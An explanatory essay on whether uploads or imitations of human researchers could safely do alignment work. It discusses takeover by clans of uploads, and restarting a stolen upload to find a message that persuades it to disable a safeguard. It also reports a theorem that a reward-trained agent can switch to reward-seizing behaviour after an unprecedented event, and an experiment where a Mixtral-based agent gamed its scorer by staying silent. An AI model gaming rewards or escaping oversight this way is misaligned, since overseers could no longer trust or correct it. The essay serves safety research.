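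Wei Dai thinks that even people with good values might not be safe. He uses the term "human safety problems" for ways in which people could go wrong in circumstances unlike those that shaped and tested them. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes his suggestion to think of a human as "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes, that has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai points out that machine learning systems often fail out of distribution and on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. He sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems.

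An exact copy gives no protection against failures that the original would also have in the upload's situation. A researcher may be honest in a world where colleagues check her work and nobody can edit her memory. She might not stay honest as an upload who lives among a thousand versions of herself and controls their memories and her own.

Copying also makes it easier to find her weaknesses. Suppose one in 10,000 carefully written messages would persuade her to switch off a safeguard. Someone trying this on the original would get only a few attempts before she became suspicious. But someone who steals an upload can restart it from the same saved state each time. After 50,000 different messages, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − e⁻⁵, or more than 99 per cent. If each attempt takes ten minutes of the upload's time and it runs a thousand times faster than a human, the search takes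 a little over eight hours. The thief can then send the successful message to every copy of her that controls a real safeguard.

Dai counts moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. One of his readers disagreed, holding that reflection leads people in all directions and instinct keeps them safe. In the reader's example, a person's grand theory of society requires killing a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, but the person has a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Uploads would have much more time to develop grand theories than anyone has had, and no one knows whether their instincts would stay strong through centuries of theorizing.

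Dai's argument is mainly an analogy, and he has asked for empirical research on how serious the problem is. Ordinary decency evidently extends some way beyond the conditions that produced it, since most people who win a lottery or spend months alone at sea do not become murderers. But these people still had human bodies, thought at human speed and had a society to return to.

Good people can also form a bad system. In the critique on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky imagines moral people who each operate one small part of a computer by following rules about which symbol to write next. If none of them understands what the program does, their goodness has no effect on the program. A laboratory could create a similar situation by dividing a problem among thousands of copies who each work for a day and see only their own piece.

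Christiano agreed that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, but hoped to combine them in ways that avoid it. Yudkowsky was more comfortable with a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, who could learn enough to understand what they were building.

### Speed, isolation and drift

Long-lived copies have more time to change, however. An upload running at a thousand times human speed lives through about seven years while its supervisor is away from Friday evening to Monday morning. When the supervisor speaks, the upload hears roughly one word every seven minutes. The upload's only practical company is other uploads, who are just as cut off from everyone else.

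Another of Wyeth's readers thought that his values had changed over ten years and that a fast copy of him would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse such changes, that minds are much more stable after childhood, and that he feels affection for the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The reader answered that people naturally approve of their present values, because they judge by those values. He guessed that only about a tenth of this approval reflects changes the earlier self would have accepted.

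An upload could become steadily stranger and be content at every stage. Its approval of its current values doesn't show that they haven't drifted, because what counts as drift depends on the earlier self's judgement.

How far an upload's values would drift depends on whether the changes add up. If a person kept 99 per cent of her values each decade, by some measure, she would keep 95 per cent over a 50-year career. At the same rate, an upload who lived through the 4,000 years in Salamon's example would keep less than 2 per cent. But if the changes were random and often reversed one another, 400 decades would typically move her values only about 20 times as far as one decade. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because no human mind has run for much more than a century.

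Self-editing could make uploads' values drift faster. Salamon compared the brain to "spaghetti code", software so tangled that nobody can improve it one part at a time. Uploads who wanted to be smarter would probably have to use the method she described, trying variations and selecting the best, and a variation that solves problems better could easily have slightly different values.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a way to prevent value drift. Each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time, before her values can diverge, and a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces her. For jobs that take longer to learn, the laboratory would save a new state once a copy had acquired the knowledge she needed. But by then she would also have had experiences that might have changed her values, so the laboratory can't keep what a researcher learns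 without risking drift.

### Competition among uploads

Economic competition may push uploads to risk values they would otherwise keep. Shulman expects that once uploads are cheap, owners will copy them until wages fall to the cost of the hardware. A slightly more productive lineage of copies can then outbid the others for computers. If a software change increases output but also the risk of insanity or altered values, the lineages that refuse it may not survive.

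Even a small advantage is enough for an altered lineage to spread through the population. If the lineage starts as one worker in a million and its numbers grow by 10 per cent a week relative to everyone else's, it makes up half the population in less than three years. Shulman warns that such competition could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and uploads would consider entirely worthless. He cites Nick Bostrom's fear that happiness, humour and conscious experience could largely disappear.

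A reader of Wyeth's essay imagined two companies. One uses only faithful uploads, while the other gives up any resemblance to human brains and builds minds that can hold a million items in working memory. Wyeth suggested that regulators could ban reckless modifications, that uploads might learn to improve themselves with almost no change to their values, or that a small team of early uploads could act decisively to end the danger. The last suggestion would give a small team great power, which is what many of the critics fear.

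Shulman thinks competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related uploads whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could store a snapshot of a worker at her most alert, run a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards without it objecting. It would also be more willing to fight than a population of self-concerned individuals. In Shulman's example, a surprise attack would destroy an enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death. For a superorganism, the loss would be no worse than everyday deletion, because it could soon replace its members on new hardware.

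A government could also fill its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of a single trusted mind, with up to one police officer per resident. Shulman points out that such a government might enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". He adds that rival superorganisms could enforce treaties through joint inspection teams, whose members would regularly be reset to a saved state so that they could not use what they learned to plan an attack. In his view, superorganisms make it easier for one group with bad values to take over permanently, but also easier to stop the competition that could destroy human values.

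In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow so large. Organisms, teams and firms share values closely on a small scale but much less on a large one. Parts of a big system adapt to different circumstances, and finding and removing the differences may take a lot of resources. A group made only of short-lived copies of one mind would also innovate less, because the mind that is best on average may be worse at every task than a specialist. Hanson expects property rights, contracts and trade to deliver most of the benefits Shulman describes. For example, copies could agree before their creation that their lives will end when they can no longer pay for hardware.

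If Hanson is right, one clan of uploads is less likely to take over the world. But his alternative is a competitive market, where Shulman expects values to erode. Such a market may also be bad for biological humans. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a Scientific American guest article on Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, reports his forecast that some biological humans would live on investments in upload companies while the rest died out. The article argues that this is too optimistic, because much cleverer uploads should find a way to take the investment income too. Humans would then become extinct, even if nobody wanted that, unless the uploads chose to support them.

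### Many people or many copies

To guard against a bad upload, Wyeth wants to upload more than ten people, at least once the technology is well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turn out to be evil, the rest can band together and enforce rules, as people do now. A laboratory might instead prefer a hundred copies of the one researcher it trusts most.

For illustration, let each person have a 1 per cent chance of abusing her power. If a laboratory uploads 100 different people and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one abuser is

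1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If an upload has a 1 per cent chance of abusing its power, and 100 identical copies of it run in identical circumstances, either all of them will abuse their power or none will. The chance of any abuse stays at 1 per cent, but if it happens, all 100 take part and no upload is left to oppose them. Whether this is safer than uploading 100 different people depends on how many abusers it takes to cause a catastrophe.

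| Abusers needed for a catastrophe | Chance with 100 different people | Chance with 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 | 26 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 3 | 7.9 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 4 | 1.8 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 0.3 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 51 | practically zero | 1 per cent |

With these numbers, copies are safer if four or fewer abusers are enough to overpower everyone else, and different people are safer if it takes five or more. Wyeth's plan therefore works well if the majority can restrain a few criminals, but badly if a single criminal can overpower everyone.

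Computer security may determine which of these worlds uploads would live in. *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) concludes that emulation is comparatively safe if computer owners can protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if that time is easy to steal. An abuser who would otherwise need allies could exploit poor security to take over other people's machines and fill them with copies of herself.

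Failures among different people would not be independent. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance that great power and isolation corrupt everyone who experiences them, the risk of catastrophe could not fall below 0.5 per cent, even if a catastrophe required many people to abuse their power. Human safety problems are largely shared in this way, so diversity is a weaker defence against them than against ordinary crime.

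The copies would not stay identical once they had different jobs. If each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong because of her own experiences, the chance that at least one of the hundred would go wrong would be about 10 per cent. Regular resets would reduce this risk, but they would also limit learning, as already described.

Copies are easier to test than different people, because whatever a laboratory learns about one saved mind applies to every copy of it. But different people are better at noticing one another's mistakes. If a researcher talks herself into believing that she ought to take control, a colleague with another outlook may object, while a copy of her will probably find the reasoning persuasive.

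### The instability argument

Uploads could also cause a catastrophe by building AI more dangerous than themselves. Salamon said that whole brain emulation is "not a stable state", because if human researchers can design AGI, simulated ones can design it faster. She expected the period of uploads to end either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. She also warned that a clan of copies of one upload might take over economically or by hacking, and then use its power to invent AI that further destabilized the world.

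This argument holds even if every upload is kind, because one of them could still make the mistake that uploads were meant to prevent.

Speed alone doesn't change the odds. Let u be the chance, in each year of the uploads' own time, that one of them builds unsafe AI, and let s be the chance that they reach a lasting safe arrangement. If both are small and constant, the chance that unsafe AI comes first is about

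u / (u + s).

If u is 1 per cent and s is 3 per cent, this is one in four, whether the uploads run at human speed or a thousand times that. Faster uploads only reach one of the two outcomes sooner. Uploads help only if they are more careful or better at cooperating than the people who would otherwise build AI. Salamon thought they probably would be, though she was much less sure that anyone could make uploads arrive before AGI.

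Dearnaley, by contrast, considers uploading more dangerous than AI, and argues that aligned AI is the only solution to the problem of uploads. If he is right, we would need aligned AI before we could safely use uploads to work on alignment. But he doesn't estimate either risk, and the danger he describes is mainly a race in which uploads keep upgrading themselves. A laboratory that prevented its uploads from doing this would avoid much of the danger, for as long as it could enforce the rule and nobody else started the race.

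Uploads might also destroy the world by accident. One forum commenter argued that even the nicest human could do so if made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, for instance through a physics experiment with an unexpected result. Another replied that a much more intelligent person would be much better at foreseeing risks. An upload would have to keep the chance of a fatal mistake below about one in 100 million per year to keep the total below 1 per cent over a million years, but only below one in 4,000 per year over a research project of 40 subjective years. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanent rule by uploads than against employing them for a limited time. The first commenter still ranked uploads above superintelligence made by machine learning, though far below a moratorium on both.

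### Proposed conditions

Almost everyone who takes these dangers seriously would choose the first uploads carefully. Shulman recommends shaping their character through selection, testing and cultivation, and Wyeth would look for philosophical competence, so that early mistakes do not become permanent. Dai replied that philosophically competent people are disproportionately atheist, so many people would object that the first uploads did not represent them. He finds carefully selected uploads somewhat acceptable but frightening, partly because power corrupts. He would prefer to pause AI for several decades and make progress in philosophy first.

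Laboratories could also limit what uploads can do. Dearnaley would forbid most digital advantages, such as running faster, duplicating oneself and merging with one's copies, or allow them only under certain conditions. An upload that wanted them might have to accept the loss of mental privacy, changes that made it more aligned, or close supervision by an aligned AI.

A limit on speed would reduce both isolation and drift. Slow computers would impose that limit without any law, which is part of why Eckersley and Sandberg think it would be safer if emulation arrived sooner. But people want uploaded alignment researchers largely because they would be fast. A researcher who runs at twice human speed can, with some patience, have a normal conversation, but she adds only one extra year of thought per year.

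Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, since more people would then be among the first uploads. They tentatively favour open science and free software, assuming people can secure the computers that run uploads, but warn that openness may make things worse if computers are hopelessly insecure.

Institutions would also have to deal with copying. If each copy had a vote, an upload could win an election by making a million copies of herself. Dearnaley would give each original person one vote to share with all their copies. He also wants a legal system run by an aligned superintelligence at least twice as smart as the smartest upload. That safeguard would not be available for the first uploads if they are supposed to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence.

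Wyeth suggests the most modest use of an upload, in which someone could run her own upload for only 20 seconds at a time to predict whether she will soon regret a step in her reasoning. That is too short for the upload to drift or seize power, but also too short for it to do research by itself, so any gain would come from making the original a better thinker.

### What the conditions would cost the uploads

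In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that many safety measures would be seriously wrong to use on a system with moral interests. They imagine that in 2080 a company makes an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. To test her values, the company tricks her into thinking she has escaped and offers her fake opportunities to copy herself or kill her enemies. When she chooses badly, engineers erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she stays aligned.

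The philosophers identify ten wrongs in this story. The company creates Emma to use her, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. Most of the proposed conditions on uploads involve at least one of these wrongs. Testing a researcher's response to power requires deceiving her, because she has to believe the power is real. A ban on self-improvement stunts her abilities, and making copies share one vote could leave each of a million copies with a millionth of a vote.

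How bad some of this would be depends on disputed questions about personal identity. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third believed or leaned towards believing that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that she dies. Sandberg, in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, describes "partial deaths" in which an emulation loses only the memories since its last backup, and says these do not seem as bad as ordinary death. On that view, deleting a copy after an hour is more like causing amnesia than killing someone. An article in Gizmodo also raises the moral question of whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can interact properly with the rest of society.

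Bradley and Saad consider two defences of Emma's treatment. The first is that the company could give her enough pleasure to make her life good overall. They answer, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her, and that the happiness of later Emmas doesn't benefit the earlier ones that the company deleted. The second is that treating her well would let a less ethical competitor win. They reply that if every company reasons this way, the companies themselves create the race they fear.

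Bradley and Saad don't claim that such treatment is unjustifiable in principle. A laboratory trying to prevent extinction would have a better excuse for it than a company selling Emma's labour, but any laboratory could claim to have that aim.

The philosophers also argue that doubt about whether Emma is conscious does not remove the problem. They think it would be reasonable to put the probability that it is at 50 per cent or more, and unreasonable to put it below 1 per cent. In the last stage of testing, copies of Emma live through about ten billion subjective years. If there is a 1 per cent chance that those years matter morally, the expected harm equals that of 100 million years of certain mistreatment.

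An exact upload of a volunteer would be in a better position than Emma. She would not need millions of years of trial and error to become coherent, and she would remember agreeing to the tests and resets. Bradley and Saad object to relying on Emma's consent partly because of manipulation, but nobody would have manipulated the volunteer into agreeing. They also point out that consent at one time does not guarantee consent later. Unlike a human volunteer, an upload who changes her mind can leave the experiment only if the laboratory lets her out, and its safety rules may forbid that.

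Mistreating uploads may also be dangerous. Dearnaley expects uploads to resent slavery as much as anyone would, and argues that even a small number of skilled and angry people is too dangerous for a technologically advanced society. A commenter answered that someone could switch off the troublemakers. That would work on a few uploads whose owners watched them closely, but not on uploads who ran the infrastructure or had learned from earlier cases to hide their anger.

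### Narrow and broad safety

An exact upload of a decent person is probably existentially safe, in the narrow sense, while she does a research job at moderate speed, does not edit herself and controls little. She does not want humanity to die and has few ways to cause it. If uploads have more power, the main dangers are that they build unsafe AI, cause an accident or create an economy in which biological humans cannot survive. None of these requires a bad person, so choosing good people is not enough to prevent them, and limits on power and speed do more.

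The case for broad safety is much weaker, because a common human fault, such as reluctance to give up power, is enough to produce a permanent tyranny if the person who has it can make her rule last. An uploaded ruler need not age, and she could staff her government with copies of herself and reset them before they had doubts. Dai fears that people with the resources of whole galaxies might do terrible things with them, or waste most of what they could achieve. Wyeth is less worried about losing 10 or 20 per cent of that potential. He thinks good government could prevent the terrible things, but admits that humanity's record is mixed, since it has factory farms as well as laws against animal cruelty.

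Broad safety also depends on whether uploads are conscious. If they are, creating and deleting them by the billion could be a moral catastrophe even if every biological human is safe and free. If they are not, and they gradually replace biological humans, nobody would be left to experience anything. A laboratory might be unable to tell which risk it was taking, because an exact upload would say it was conscious in either case.

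## How much error an imitation can carry

Training will not produce an exact imitation of a researcher, so a laboratory that wants to use one has to decide how much error it can accept. Before it can check whether an imitation is accurate enough, it must specify which events it wants to avoid, the highest probability it will accept for each, and the length of job and situations those limits cover. For example, it might require that the imitation have less than a one-in-a-million chance of emailing the laboratory's passwords to a stranger during a day's work. Training instead gives developers an average score for how well the imitation predicts what the human did. Even with an excellent average score, the chance of that email can be far above one in a million.

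### What a good score allows

Log loss is the usual name for the negative-logarithm score described earlier. Even a perfect imitation has some log loss, because people are partly unpredictable. Suppose the researcher declines 75 per cent of review requests and accepts the rest. A model that assigns these same probabilities has an average log loss of about 0.56, the lowest possible. A model that puts the chance of declining at 60 per cent averages about 0.61. The excess of 0.05 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the researcher to the model, which measures how much worse the model predicts her than a perfect imitation would.

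The same measure works for whole courses of action. Let x be everything the researcher might type in a day, h(x) the probability that she types it, and m(x) the probability that the imitation does. Then the excess is

D(h‖m) = Σₓ h(x) ln [h(x) / m(x)].

Suppose she would never send the passwords, and the imitation sends them with probability q but otherwise matches her. It gives everything she might really type (1 − q) times the correct probability, so the excess is −ln(1 − q). An excess of 0.02 allows q to be about 2 per cent. At that rate, if a thousand copies work for a day, about 20 of them send the passwords. The same excess could also come entirely from harmless errors, such as signing off with "Best wishes" too often, and we could not tell which from the score alone.

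Swapping the two probabilities gives a stricter measure:

D(m‖h) = Σₓ m(x) ln [m(x) / h(x)].

This is infinite if the imitation has any chance of doing something she never would. To get a finite number, suppose she would send the passwords on one day in a billion. An excess of 0.02 in this direction then limits the imitation's chance of sending them to only about 0.15 per cent.

| Divergence | Largest chance if D(h‖m) has this value | Largest chance if D(m‖h) has this value |
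|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 0.02 | 2.0 per cent | 0.15 per cent |
| 0.002 | 0.20 per cent | 0.018 per cent |

Ordinary training reduces the first divergence, which is also the aim Cohen gives for his own method in the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*. Cohen and colleagues warn in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that developers can typically expect only this divergence to be small. The training records contain what the researcher did, and she never sent the passwords, so no record directly tests the probability the model gives to sending them. Training lowers that probability only because it takes probability away from the things she does. If her day's typing has a total log loss of 10,000, removing a 2 per cent chance of disaster lowers it by 0.02.

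Developers also can't calculate the excess from the score, because they don't know how unpredictable the researcher is. They can tell which of two models predicts her better, but not how far the better one is from perfect.

A laboratory could run the imitation many times and look for disasters directly. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an event that happens on 2 per cent of days, it would have to watch about 150 simulated days. For a one-in-a-million event, it would need about three million. Cohen and Hutter's argument assumes that an advanced imitation is hard to tell from a human, but a judge who watched an imitation for 100 days would have a 90 per cent chance of missing a disaster with a daily probability of 0.1 per cent. If the laboratory then ran a thousand copies, the disaster would more likely than not happen on the first day.

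### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Log losses add up over a course of action, so a small excess per word can become a large excess per day. If the imitation writes 10,000 words a day, keeping the daily excess to 0.02 requires an average excess of no more than two millionths per word along the path the researcher would take.

Once the imitation leaves that path, its training score gives little information about what it will do next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell. If an imitation has probability e of making a mistake at each step in situations the human encounters, it can make as many as eT² mistakes over T steps, because one mistake may lead to situations the human never encountered.

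Suppose an imitation has a one in a thousand chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step after that mistake wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 5 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if each mistake had no effect on later steps. Over 1,000 steps it makes about 370, compared with 1.

Ross and colleagues reduce this growth with a method called DAgger. They let the imitation act, ask the human what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the records and train again. After enough rounds, the extra harm is about u × e × T, where e is now the error rate in the situations the imitation reaches, and u is the most harm one mistake can do if the human takes over immediately afterwards. If the imitation accepts a review it should have declined, she can apologise and withdraw, so u is small. If it sends the passwords, she can't get them back, so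 u is large and the method may be no better than ordinary training.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where a learner can fail as often as it needs to, but a laboratory can't let an imitation make irreversible mistakes to collect corrections.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that training with log loss on complete recordings can do much better than T² growth. Its first result covers an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that applies one rule at every step. If the learner's candidate rules include the expert's, the number of recordings needed to make any departure from the expert's path unlikely does not grow with the length of the recordings. The total error then grows only in proportion to T, even though nobody consults the expert during training. In experiments with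 a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitations did not get worse relative to the expert as runs got longer.

A human researcher is harder to imitate than this expert for two reasons. First, she doesn't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that for such experts the T² growth can be unavoidable unless mistakes are fairly easy to recover from. Second, it's very unlikely that any setting of a neural network's adjustable numbers reproduces her exactly. For example, she might rely on a conversation from last year when the network can take in only the last few hundred pages.

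Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this second problem in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure error over whole sequences with the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. Next-word training can produce a model whose error is larger than the best available model's by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. If the best model had an error of 0.0001 on texts of 1,000 words, training might produce one with an error of around 0.1.

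With unlimited computing power, a different method could avoid this growth. But Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each step can avoid it in general, even one that asks the expert along the way. For a simplified family of language models, they also show that no efficient method can remove the growth entirely if a standard conjecture in cryptography is true. These are worst-case results, and a real network may do much better. But they show that even when a network can represent a good imitation, finding the best one it can represent is a separate problem.

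### Asking before acting

Cohen and colleagues, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, have the imitation ask the human before it makes a mistake. It keeps a list of possible models of her, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts her choices well. At every step:

1. It goes down the list from the most probable model and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it. The number α is small and chosen in advance.
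2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the human, who chooses the action herself.

Suppose it has kept two models of how the researcher would respond to an email.

| Action | Model A | Model B | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
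| Decline | 75 per cent | 60 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Accept | 25 per cent | 30 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Send the passwords | 0 | 10 per cent | 0 |
| Ask the researcher | | | 15 per cent |

An imitation that averaged the two models with equal weights would send the passwords 5 per cent of the time. The cautious imitation sends them only if the researcher chooses to, and it doesn't have to identify which model is right.

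As long as the true model of the researcher is among those it has kept, the imitation never gives an action a higher probability than she would, so it won't do anything she would never do. The probability that the true model is always kept is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight that model had at the start. If α is a thousandth of w, the probability is at least 99.9 per cent. The imitation also asks her less and less often. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over all time is finite, so θₜ can't keep returning to 10 per cent, or any other fixed level above zero, forever.

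The guarantee is weaker for events that she would cause rarely. At a single step, the imitation either acts by itself, with at most her probability, or asks her, so an action's total probability can at most double. Over many steps, these increases can multiply. The paper's theorem on unlikely events allows for this. Let p be the probability that the human would cause a bad event within t steps, and let s = A(24/w + 12)/α³, where A is the number of possible actions. The probability that the imitation causes the event while the true model stays among the kept ones is at most

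t²s / [ln y − 3 ln ln(1 + y^(1/3))]³, where y = t²s/(27p).

This limit goes to zero as p does, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 1/2, α = 1/20 and p at one in a billion, the formula gives about 68 for a single step, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. So the theorem establishes that very unlikely events stay unlikely in principle, but it can't show that an imitation meets the laboratory's one-in-a-million requirement unless p is far smaller than one in a billion.

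The method did better in a toy example than the formula suggests. The human recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. The imitation considers about half a million models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her about 487 times per run, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation at only three steps in eight, so it asked her at about 4 per cent of those steps.

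Cohen and colleagues assume that the true model is on the list from the start, which they admit is unrealistic in many settings. They also assume that the human is always available and that the world reacts to an action the same way whoever chose it. The laboratory has to choose α without knowing w, and the paper gives no general advice on estimating w. The theorems also ignore how much computation the method needs, and a list long enough to include a good model of a researcher would be far too long to update after every keystroke.

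Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use similarity between situations instead of a list of weighted models. Their learner asks a mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. They assume that what the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the possible mentor policies are simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. Under these assumptions, the learner's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks for help both approach zero as the period grows longer.

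Most learning theory guarantees only that the average error per step goes to zero, which is not enough when one error can be fatal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third, and so on. Over 999 steps the average chance is only about 0.65 per cent, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is one in a thousand.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that without some limit on how complicated the mentor can be, a learner that doesn't keep asking for help at a steady rate is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same idea to make another learning algorithm safe, by having the learner follow that algorithm in familiar states and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. The learner's goal can also be to limit total irreversible damage, which suits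 a laboratory that fears many small harms as well as one disaster.

An imitation of a researcher may have trouble judging how similar two situations are. An email from a colleague and one from a thief impersonating that colleague may differ by one letter in the address, but the researcher would answer them very differently. The method needs a way to describe situations that makes these two emails very different.

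### A fast imitation and a slow human

Asking for help works badly when an imitation thinks a thousand times faster than the human it asks. In the travel agency, the imitation asked about once every 67 steps. Suppose each step takes the human a minute. The fast imitation would work for about four seconds before each question, then wait a minute for the answer. It would work about 63 times as fast as the human could alone, and she would spend 94 per cent of her time answering it. If she were available for only eight hours a day, the average speed-up would fall to about 21. A thousand copies would need hundreds of people like her, unless the copies could share answers.

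The imitation should ask fewer questions as it learns, but research is supposed to lead to unfamiliar problems, where it has to ask.

A deeper difficulty is that the theorems assume someone can ask the human for her next action after any history, which nobody can do when the history is very long. After nine hours alone, the imitation has had about a year of experience, and it should now act as the researcher would after that year. She hasn't lived through it. She can read a summary and give her opinion, but that is evidence about how she responds to summaries, rather than how she would act after the year itself.

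The laboratory could slow the imitation down, but that would remove much of the reason for having it. It could let the imitation act when no answer comes, but then the guarantee would no longer apply. Or it could have a second imitation answer the questions, but then any mistake the two shared would go uncorrected.

### Optimising on top of an imitation

All of these results concern an imitation that people use as it is. Developers usually go on to train it for reward, with the KL penalty described earlier. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives a formula for the best possible agent under such a penalty. If the predictor takes a course of action x with probability m(x), and x earns reward r(x), the agent takes it with probability

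m(x) × e^(r(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The formula measures reward in units that make the penalty equal to the divergence.)

Suppose sending the passwords earns 10 more units of reward than anything else. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, an agent that starts from the imitation with a 2 per cent chance of sending them would send them 99.8 per cent of the time. If the predictor had matched the researcher's true chance of one in a billion, the agent would send them about 0.002 per cent of the time. So an error that might be tolerable in a plain imitation can become a near certainty after training for reward.

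Cohen and colleagues prove that small divergences do not add up as distances do. An agent's divergence from the researcher can be infinite even when the agent is very close to the imitation and the researcher is also very close to the imitation by the measure that training reduces. For example, if the researcher would never send the passwords, an agent identical to the 2 per cent imitation diverges infinitely from her, because it might send them.

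Their main theorem explains why more data may not solve the problem. Suppose an ideal imitation uses the Solomonoff prior, the preference for short explanations described earlier. For each explanation of the researcher's behaviour, another makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that she will do whatever earns the most reward. No record can count against the second explanation, because the event hasn't happened yet. If describing the event and the change takes 20 extra bits, the second explanation keeps at least about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first one's weight.

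A plain imitation would therefore rarely follow it. But an agent trained for reward can wait for the event and then switch to the rewarding behaviour, which adds at most about 14 units of divergence (20 × ln 2) in total, however long the behaviour continues. More records increase this divergence only by using up the simple events, and new simple events keep coming. The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The paper notes that makers of self-driving cars have a similar problem, because they keep meeting road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

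The theorem is about an imaginary predictor, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model much weaker than today's. An agent built on it played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The researchers capped the agent's total divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 units over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

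The agents learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing too. The scoring program counted an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agents used most of their budget in the first few replies, and staying silent after that used almost none of it. With the larger budget, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the conversation. Another language model compared transcripts and rated plain Mixtral above the agent with 20 units 89 per cent of the time, and above the agent with 10 units 85 per cent.

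A divergence budget of 10 units allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce roughly once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence, so the agent was probably further from real people than from Mixtral's imitation of them. Silence was no less common in longer conversations with the same total budget, although the divergence per token was smaller. Developers who limit divergence should therefore measure it over everything an agent does, not per token.

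The experiment supports the idea that an agent can easily push a predictor into simple behaviour that people would not show. In this case the behaviour was a teacher staying silent, which is annoying but not catastrophic. The experiment doesn't test the more frightening part of the theory, in which the simple behaviour is a plan to take control of the reward, because the agent was far too weak for that.

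As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitation that asks for help. As long as the true model is among those it has kept, that imitation never overestimates the probability of an action, so a limit on the agent's divergence from the imitation also limits its divergence from the human to the same amount. If she would never do something, no finite budget allows the agent to do it. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

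Nobody knew how to build this for a large model when they wrote. One approach would be to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives, but the authors are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might overlook the same possibility. They also accept that the agent would sometimes have to stop and ask, and that keeping it from very inhuman behaviour could limit how far it exceeds human ability. This could seriously hinder alignment research, since an agent held to what the researcher might do would probably have to stop and ask whenever it had an idea unlike any of hers.

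## Whether an imitation can do research that no human has yet done

Nobody has done the alignment research that laboratories most want, so an imitation has no record of it to learn from. A laboratory could ask a predictive model for an essay that a researcher will write in the future, or would write in a safer world. Or it could imitate the researcher as she is today and let the imitation make discoveries itself. But the predictive model may return someone else's work, and an imitation that makes discoveries has to keep learning, so it could stop being an imitation.

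### An essay from 2050

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks simulating alignment researchers is easily the best of the simple plans for solving alignment. But he warns that uploading a researcher is very different from asking a language model to predict what the researcher will write.

An upload could spend thirty years thinking in a simulated town that contains no AI capable of taking over. With a language model, people usually imagine typing Wentworth's name and the date 2050 and reading the output. The model then has to predict what would appear under his name in 2050, which depends on what happens to the world before then, including whether an AI takes over.

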